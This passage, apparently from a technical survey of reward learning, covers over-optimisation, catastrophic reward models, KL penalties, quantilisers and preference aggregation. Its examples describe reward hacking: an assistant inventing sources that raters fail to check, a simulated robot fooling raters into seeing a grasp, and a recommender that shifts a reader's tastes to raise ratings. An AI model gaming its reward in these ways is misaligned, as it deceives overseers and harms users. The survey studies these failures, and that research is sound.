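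E[R* | R̂ = r] = r · Var(R*) / (Var(R*) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so on average a fifth of the winning score is error. The winner's true reward still rises with N, but more slowly than its score.

A different kind of error has a much worse effect. Suppose another reward model scores almost every answer exactly right, but one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the model rewards. These flawed answers have a true reward of −3 and a learned reward of 5.

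| Candidates (N) | Noisy model: learned reward | Noisy model: true reward | Rare flaw: learned reward | Rare flaw: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 2.75 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 4.35 | −0.71 |

For the model with the rare flaw, the true reward peaks at about 2.0 near N = 70 and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising. This fall, called over-optimisation, happens even though this model has a mean squared error of only 0.064, compared with 0.25 for the noisy model.

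### How little error is enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how accurate a reward model has to be before no amount of optimisation can make it disastrous. Their rewards score states of the world. An optimiser takes a reward model R̂, a starting distribution p that covers every state, and a number k ≥ 0 for optimising power, and returns a new distribution over states. It must meet four conditions:

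- at k = 0, the distribution is still p
- the expected learned reward never falls as k grows
- as k goes to infinity, the probability that the learned reward exceeds any level below its maximum approaches 1
- the expected learned reward approaches its maximum

The last two conditions are equivalent for bounded rewards. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which gives each state s a probability proportional to p(s) · exp(k R̂(s)).

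A reward model is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, the expected true reward is at or below η in the limit of large k. If η is the lowest true reward of any state, the model is simply called catastrophic. The definition is demanding because it excludes reward models that lead to this outcome under only some optimisers.

Their railway example has only four states. Two trains approach a junction, and the system sets a switch for each. The people in charge want both trains to go straight. If only one train turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

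| Outcome | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the four scores are correct, but the crash has the highest learned reward, so every optimiser eventually causes it. How soon this happens depends on the starting distribution. The next table gives the expected true reward under the Boltzmann optimiser, first with all four outcomes equally likely at the start, then with a 1% chance of a crash and a 33% chance of each of the other three.

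| Optimising power (k) | Equal chances at the start | 1% chance of a crash at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When crashes start out rare, moderate optimisation helps. An engineer who stopped testing at k = 10 would reasonably conclude that the system works well.

In the general finite case, training guarantees that the learned and true rewards differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues scale rewards from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). If true rewards vary and no state has a true reward of 1, a catastrophic reward model can meet the guarantee exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is when the guarantee allows at least one wrong score. For example, twenty on-off switches have 1,048,576 possible states, and a reward model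 could score all but one of them correctly and still be catastrophic.

A catastrophic reward model needs more errors when some states are perfect, meaning that their true reward is already the maximum. If going straight had a true reward of 1.0, overrating the crash could only make the two tie, and some optimisers would choose the safe outcome. A catastrophic model would also have to underrate going straight, which takes a second error. In general, if the true reward has at least three different values, the number of errors needed is one more than the number of perfect states.

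In the continuous setting, n numbers between 0 and 1 describe the state of the world, and the true and learned rewards both vary continuously with them. Training guarantees that the two rewards differ by more than a tolerance α on less than a fraction β of states, weighted by the probability density from which states are sampled. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic reward model can always meet this guarantee, however small α and β are. Their construction adds a thin spike to the true reward at its worst state and makes small adjustments elsewhere. When there are many dimensions, the spike can be fairly wide in each one and still occupy very little volume. In ten dimensions, a region that covers a tenth of the range in each has one ten-billionth of the total volume, and a billion uniformly random tests would have about a 90% chance of all missing it.

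In the attribute setting, people care about a list of attributes, and more of any attribute is always better. The reward model includes every attribute but may trade them off differently. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that cares about customer satisfaction (a) and the number of meals served (b). Suppose that a and b can be any non-negative amounts with a² + b² ≤ 1, and that the true reward is 2a + b. The highest achievable true reward is about 2.24, but a system that maximises a + 2b gets about 1.79.

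Other trade-offs could lead to worse outcomes. For a bounded set of possible outcomes, the theorem states that an η-catastrophic reward model exists exactly when some outcome on the efficient frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, has a true reward of η or less. In this example, the worst outcome on the frontier is the maximum number of meals with no satisfaction, which has a true reward of 1. Including every attribute provides some protection, because the system can't be driven to an outcome with no meals and no satisfaction. Only unusually shaped sets of outcomes allow a fully catastrophic model.

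These theorems show that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that their spike is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural reward models that meet a strict guarantee to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the reward models that training produces. One candidate is a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability of each function would then depend on the programming language used to define simplicity, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann.

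Kang's guarantee for greedy learning assumes a compact class of rewards, which rules out this construction because such a class cannot contain ever-thinner spikes of the same height.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true reward of many answers, which is too expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each pair of answers, they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. This design measures how well a proxy copies the gold model, but not how well the gold model matches people's judgements.

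They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the original policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(a | x) / π₀(a | x) ) ], with a ∼ π

This is the average logarithm of the ratio used to define coverage, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

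With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score relative to the original policy fitted these curves:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold score of α²/(4β). Halving β would double the peak gold score, but reaching it would require four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted new results well when they tested it at N up to 60,000.

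Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may be wasteful or dangerous for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

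Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and focused on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label the data. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N up to 8,192.

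This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all three proxy sizes, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% with error-free labels and about 95% to 96% with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed a third of them.

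This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and the same increase again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. But log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%), and under that curve 150 million would be enough. The statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but not for the smallest.

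Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Reaching the peak also requires stopping at the right N, which Aouad and colleagues could find only because they had the gold scores.

They derive the square root from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average true reward can rise by at most

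σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Their advice is to let K grow in proportion to log(pM), because a larger budget adds risk without raising this limit. If p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the limit stops rising at K = 5.3. Developers don't know p, though, and real reward models generalise from compared answers to new ones, which independence rules out in this model.

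### Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

More data improved the gold score after optimisation in both studies. Gao and colleagues found little improvement until they used more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Training once on four times as much data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference.

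They also tested the hypothesis that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss. The results at N = 1,000 supported this only weakly.

The proxies in this evidence share a training method and a source of labels. Their errors are probably of similar kinds, so a proxy with a lower average error is likely to make fewer disastrous errors. Average error is a less reliable guide when models make different kinds of error. The model with the rare flaw had a quarter of the noisy model's average error but gave a far worse answer at N = 1,000.

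### A penalty for moving away from the original policy

Developers commonly limit optimisation by subtracting a KL penalty from the learned reward. The policy then maximises

E[ R̂(x, a) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the sampling policy from the analysis by Kang, with 1/τ in place of η:

π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp( R̂(x, a) / τ )

Kang shows that if learned rewards lie between −B and B, the probability this policy assigns to any answer differs from the original policy's by at most a factor of exp(2B/τ). This policy also never gives an answer to which the original policy assigns zero probability.

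In the rare-fabrication example, the original assistant fabricates 0.1% of the time, and the reward model's only error is scoring a fabrication 2.0 instead of −1.0.

| Penalty (τ) | KL in nats | Fabricated | Learned reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.9% | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 18.5% | 1.16 | 0.40 |
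| 0.1 | 6.61 | 97.3% | 1.97 | 1.95 |

A moderate penalty produces a better policy than the original, but a weak one produces a far worse policy. The learned reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer can't use it to decide where to stop, but could use fresh labels on the new policy's answers.

The penalty restrains good changes as much as bad ones. If the rare answer really were worth 2.0, a penalty of 0.5 would still keep it to 0.9% of answers.

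Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early did. At any given KL divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but its gold score was not measurably higher. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its true reward is no better than the original policy's.

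A policy can raise its average learned reward by very occasionally giving answers that the reward model absurdly overrates, while nearly all its answers stay the same. Suppose that under the original policy the learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the average learned reward and produces a KL divergence from the original policy of 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If learned rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

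"Catastrophic" has a milder meaning here than in the work of Cross and colleagues, since the policy ends up useless rather than as harmful as possible. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that such policies are only one way to score highly, and that ordinary training with a fixed penalty may not find them. They expect this failure to be more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to hit a target. A bounded reward prevents it.

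For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true rewards have no upper bound and the errors are independent of them. They say that this independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. It fails in the fabrication example, where the error falls on the worst answer. A weak penalty therefore results in that answer being chosen, even though every reward is bounded and the tails are as light as possible.

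They also examined the tails of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal. They searched for sequences that it overrated and found one that scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average. But the sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These rewards are probably light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors are too. Both reward models are small and old by current standards, so the finding may not hold for newer ones.

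### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, which limits optimisation in a way that works even when errors are heavy-tailed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. In value learning, it ranks actions by the learned reward.

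A quantiliser takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. This bound doesn't require knowing what the cost is or where the reward model is wrong. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same cost guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

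In the bridge example, fabrications are 0.1% of all answers. The top tenth contains all of them, and the rest of it is sourced answers. The quantiliser therefore fabricates 1% of the time and has a regret of 0.02. At q = 0.01 it fabricates 10% of the time, and at q = 0.001 it always does, so the bound is exact in this example. Like the KL penalty, the quantiliser also limits how often it gives rare answers that deserve their high scores.

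Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what the errors are like. *When to use quantilization* argues that quantilising does best when actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If no action's true reward is more than c below its score, taking the top-scoring action guarantees a true reward of at least the top score minus c.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related guarantee for cases like the million switch settings with one wrong score. Its agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If only a small fraction of states have corrupted rewards, the agent's average regret is close to zero. An optimiser would pick the one corrupted state, but this agent is unlikely to settle there when many other states also score above the threshold.

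A quantiliser needs a good base distribution. In the railway example with a 1% chance of a crash, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 crashes 10% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.81. With all four outcomes equally likely, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 crashes half the time and earns 0.45, less than setting the switches at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. It also warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. In the railway example with a 1% chance of a crash, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the average true reward from 0.81 to zero.

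MIRI notes that quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. A system that quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1 can make a particular three-step plan up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and this limit grows tenfold with every further step. Quantilising whole plans keeps the limit at 10, but the system then has to choose among complete plans in advance.

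*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep the rule when it improves itself or builds other systems. For example, it might hand its task to a system that maximises the learned reward. MIRI answers that a quantiliser will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That holds only if the people or systems whose actions the base distribution describes rarely delegate in this way.

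## Whether labels and choices express what people value

Limiting optimisation guards against a reward model's errors in predicting its target, which is the rater's number in reward regression and the demonstrator's choice in the margin loss. But either target can fail to reflect what the person values, even when that person makes no mistakes.

### Rewarding a step for what it leads to

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses this example to show why an assistant needs to know which explanation is right. If the person enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if the person would rather have ice cream, it should look for a healthier kind.

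The paper separates the reward r(s) of being in a state s from the state's long-run value V\*(s). Long-run value is the extra reward that the best policy collects from s onwards, compared with its own average r\* per step:

V\*(s) = E[ Σₜ (r(Sₜ) − r\*) ], starting from s

A learned reward confuses the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V\*

where β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion.

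The paper's example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal with a large reward M. In the first two states, the system can stay or try to move on. Moving from the common state succeeds only with probability ε, but moving from the intermediate state always reaches the goal. The goal leads back to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a system that always moves takes 17 steps per round on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, so its average reward is 1.12 per step, the highest possible. The table lists long-run values relative to the common state.

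| State | True reward | Long-run value | Learned reward with β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.76 | 1.66 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.83 |

Under the learned reward, always moving earns 1.26 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 1.66. The system therefore stays there, one step from the goal, and earns a true reward of −1 per step, which is the lowest possible average.

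In this example, the failure begins at a β of about 0.13. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, it begins at 0.002. More generally, the theorem shows that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, every policy that is best under the learned reward earns −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Ordinary preference learning can produce this confusion. Suppose people compare two steps from the same state and judge each by the prospects of the state it leads to. If a learner models their choices as based on immediate reward, then with unlimited data that link all the states, it will fit r̂ = V\* plus a constant. This is complete confusion, and with ε = 1/15 the system gets stuck whenever M exceeds about 1.08.

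Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The agent received learned reward for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and according to the paper, its definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. The paper says problems are likely where a system can't return often to highly rewarding states but can stay in promising ones with poor rewards. In its hypothetical example, an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and none once the patient is cured and leaves. The therapist may therefore never progress to longer exercises.

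### Preferences that reflect regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) reach a less alarming conclusion from a similar starting point in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They assume that people compare pieces of behaviour by regret, which is how far each falls short of the best decisions available.

In one example from Knox and colleagues, each step has a reward of −1. Two trajectories each take two steps, one toward the goal and the other away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual preference model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either. The trajectory toward the goal has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 4, so the regret model gives a probability of σ(4), about 98%, for choosing the first. Knox and colleagues report that the regret model also fitted people's actual preferences better in their earlier work.

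The quantity behind these choices is the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The optimal advantage function, A\*, is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other, and its sum over a trajectory is minus the regret. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by reward, the learner fits an approximation to A\* and treats it as the reward.

Using A\* as the reward does no harm if the fit is exact. No policy can collect more than zero in total, and a policy collects zero only by always taking the best action. Using A\* this way also amounts to potential-based shaping with Φ = V\*, which preserves the best policies. In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of −2.12 and moving on has one of 0, so the system moves on.

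The two models of human choice are closer than these results suggest. If transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state, judging by regret gives the same choices as judging by the reward so far plus the reward still obtainable from the final state. Much of the difference comes from which reward functions the learner can fit. If the reward depends only on the state, the learner can reward a move to an intermediate state only by rewarding the state itself, and the system then receives that reward again for every step it stays there. Making the reward depend on actions as well lets the learner reward the move instead.

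An approximate fit is riskier. Knox and colleagues compare trajectories of equal length, so adding 0.1 to the score of every step changes none of the predicted choices. But a system that receives 0.1 for every good step may collect more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task. They find that such errors matter when the best action's learned score is not zero, and that the damage depends on how much reward the system can collect in a loop. They recommend skipping reinforcement learning and taking the action with the highest learned advantage, because a constant offset doesn't change which action that is.

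They interpret the usual training of chat models in this way. Developers typically train the model to maximise the score of each answer, not the total over the conversation. If a judge prefers a hedged answer because they expect a sourced one to follow, that preference is useful information as long as the sourced answer does follow. The same score causes trouble if a developer later adds it up over many turns.

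### What raters cannot see

Raters can know what they want and still reward the wrong thing, because their ratings depend on what they can observe. OpenAI described an example in a 2017 post about its research on learning from human preferences. People watched clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped raters judge depth.

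More ratings of the same clips would not have helped, because the raters agreed with one another for the same wrong reason. The assistant that answers questions about a bridge can benefit from the same weakness. Suppose that raters give a fabricated source 1.0 if they don't check it and −1.0 if they do. If they check a fraction c of the answers, the average label is

(1 − c) × 1.0 + c × (−1.0) = 1 − 2c

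An honest hedge is worth 0.6, and a fabrication gets a higher average label than the hedge whenever raters check fewer than 20% of answers. If they check 10%, regression correctly estimates the fabrication's average label as 0.8. That average would fall to the fabrication's true reward of −1.0 only if raters checked every answer.

Raters need more time, tools or expertise to check more answers, and each of these costs money. The right check also depends on the flaw, because the cues that exposed the robot's trick would not expose an invented citation.

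### How one reward settles disagreement

People who see everything and know what they want can still want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that treats reward learning as a voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, they explain, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random competing answer:

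Borda(y) = E[ P(y preferred to y′) ]

Here y′ comes from the distribution that supplies answers for comparison.

Suppose a user asks whether their city should close a street to cars, and the assistant can make a direct recommendation, give a balanced summary or refuse. Sixty percent of raters rank the direct recommendation first, the balanced summary second and the refusal last. The other 40% rank the balanced summary first, the refusal second and the direct recommendation last. Every pair of answers is equally common in the data.

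| Answer | Preferred to direct | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to refusal | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The balanced answer gets the highest reward, although 60% of people like the direct one best. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its competitors, equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate against the same competitors, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

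Whether this outcome is a fault is debatable. Nobody ranks the balanced answer last, while 40% of people rank the direct one last. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda rule favours answers with broad acceptance, but also mention the classic complaint that it favours bland ones. Some developers replace each set of judgements with its majority verdict before fitting the reward model. In this example, the direct answer would then win both of its comparisons and come first.

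The result also depends on which answers the language model produces. If refusals make up less than a fifth of the answers sampled for comparison, the direct answer overtakes the balanced one, because the balanced answer has fewer refusals to beat, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Near-copies of an answer can shift the result in the same way. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

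A restricted reward model can do worse than the Borda rule. When every answer has its own score, an answer that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher reward. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward model can give that answer the lower reward, because the same few weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B by 0.41 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. A then wins 60% of comparisons. A also wins 60% if nine people in ten prefer A by 0.69 and the tenth prefers B by 8, but in that case B has the higher average reward. With one comparison per person, no amount of data can distinguish these two populations. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences, under some conditions on its structure.

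Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that many users rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, so a prompt's topic can be correlated with who rates the answer. In their hypothetical example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model given only the prompt and the answer may then favour jargon for anyone who asks about those topics, even though the preference comes from the experts who usually ask. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this correlation, but experts and other users would still have different tastes, and a single reward would have to average over them.

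### Learning each value separately

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn one reward function for each named value, such as comfort or sustainability, and then the weights that a particular person gives to those values. This preserves part of the disagreement between people.

In their example, a traveller chooses between two routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who weights efficiency twice as heavily gets

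city centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

This traveller takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient and efficiency has the larger weight. The weights are meaningful only relative to the units, so measuring time in minutes instead of hours would change them.

Learning has two stages. In the first, experts compare trajectories with respect to one value at a time and state how much better one is than the other. A neural network fits these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. The comparisons must be graded because the second stage adds the values together in a weighted sum, using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain a person's behaviour.

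The tests used simulated agents, including a firefighter who weighs professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many lives as possible even under dangerous conditions. The method recovered the weights to within about 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between random trajectories.

The second test used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights reproduced the agents' route choices but were sometimes wrong. For one agent that gave sustainability a weight of 0 and efficiency 0.67, the method estimated 0.15 and 0.45. Fast roads also saved fuel in this simulation, so different weights led to the same routes. The wrong weights would matter if the agent switched to an electric car, because faster routes would then no longer save fuel.

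These are favourable conditions. For the second stage, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the learner the agents' full policies rather than a sample of their trips. The method also assumes that everyone understands each value in roughly the same way, that people trade values off linearly, and that nobody wants less of any value. The firefighters could therefore disagree about how much professionalism matters, but not about what it is. Many human disagreements are about what a value means, as when two people both care about fairness but one takes it to mean equal shares and the other shares in proportion to work.

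*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a related method, also tested in synthetic environments, that uses clustering to represent the different value systems within a group. When a system has several sets of weights, someone still has to decide which to use for an action that affects everybody.

### Whether there is a single reward to learn

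In each difficulty so far, every person has a true reward, but the data distort it or the learner averages it away. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject the assumption that everyone has such a reward. They argue that preferences don't capture the rich content of human values, and that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Someone torn between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no fixed way to weigh one against the other. If so, a learner that asks them to compare the options will still get an answer and fit a number to it, but the number won't measure a preference they had before they were asked.

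They propose instead aligning a system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate. For example, a good medical assistant would follow norms of care and honesty that patients, doctors and others could accept, whether or not those norms maximise anyone's reward.

Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. Suppose a reader rates analytical articles 1.0 and angry ones 0.2, but a month of angry articles shifts these ratings to 0.3 and 1.5. With one rating per month, a system that always shows analysis collects 12 in a year, while one that always shows angry articles collects 0.2 + 11 × 1.5 = 16.7. Maximising ratings therefore favours changing the reader's tastes. The year of angry articles is worth only 2.4 by the original tastes, but a year of analysis would have been worth only 3.6 by the new ones.

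*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and finds that each one either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too averse to risk. Freezing the reader's original tastes, for instance, would protect them from manipulation but also block changes that come from learning something.

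One reply is that the true reward can be what a person would want after seeing the relevant facts and thinking them through. Nobody can observe this ideal, but it explains why some labels are mistakes. The people who rated the robot, for example, would have withdrawn their approval after seeing the scene from another angle. This reply is strongest where people agree on what counts as a correction. It is weaker for the reader, who may reach a different conclusion by reflecting after a month of angry articles than by reflecting before it.

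A more modest reply is that a reward can be useful without being complete or final. A navigation system can suggest a good route without knowing everything the driver values. Leike and colleagues already have users keep giving feedback while the system learns, so the reward model is always provisional. This feedback can correct errors that people notice and can reverse, but it doesn't by itself prevent a system from influencing the feedback it will later receive.

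### Many requirements instead of one objective

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, avoid assuming access to a single true reward. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of when success on a sample carries over to new examples. It represents what people want by a distribution T over requirements. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations in which it matters, and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a model h that minimises the probability of failing a randomly drawn requirement:

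P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ), with (ℓ, D, τ) ∼ T and x ∼ D

The main example for Aligned-PAC is a self-driving car. A model that imitates human drivers can lower its average loss by predicting ordinary lane positions more precisely while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. Aligned-PAC sets a separate threshold for hazard avoidance, measured on its own set of situations. Once the model meets the imitation requirement, better imitation has no further benefit and can't make up for hitting something.

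Developers train on some requirements and test on others that the model has never encountered. The simplest test draws n requirements and k fresh examples for each, and accepts the model only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. To detect models that exceed the threshold by more than γ on over a fraction ε of requirements, the validation theorem needs

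k = log 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 log(1/δ) / ε

both rounded up, where δ is the largest acceptable probability of passing such a model. With γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in all.

With 35 examples, a violation of more than 0.1 shows up at least half the time. If over 5% of requirements have such violations, each draw has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing one, and the probability that 120 draws expose none is at most 0.975¹²⁰, or just under 5%. This bound holds for a model of any size, provided the developers finalize the model before the test. If they revise it after seeing the results, they need new requirements. A model that only just meets its thresholds may fail because of sampling noise.

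Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on its training requirements takes far more data. With squared violations as the measure, the simplest method needs 14,023 new requirements to estimate this gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The total number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε³, where ε is now the required accuracy. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give another method for which this total grows only as 1/ε², but they prove that the number of new requirements must still grow as 1/ε² in the worst case.

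They also give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the model handles worst. The method provably satisfies all the training requirements if some model can meet every one with room to spare and if ordinary training reliably finds a good model for each weighting. The main question they leave open is whether success on the training requirements carries over to new ones.

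All these guarantees are relative to T, which people have to construct. Suppose that "never invent a source" makes up 1% of T. An assistant that always breaks this rule but comfortably meets all the others is within the 5% allowance, and there is a 30% chance that 120 draws won't include the rule at all. Giving the rule more weight would help, but someone would have to judge how much it matters compared with everything else, much as someone had to when choosing −1.0 for a fabrication.

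Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it might share blind spots with the model being tested. Each requirement also needs its own measure of loss. If that measure comes from raters who don't check sources, an assistant can pass the test on thousands of new examples while still making up sources.
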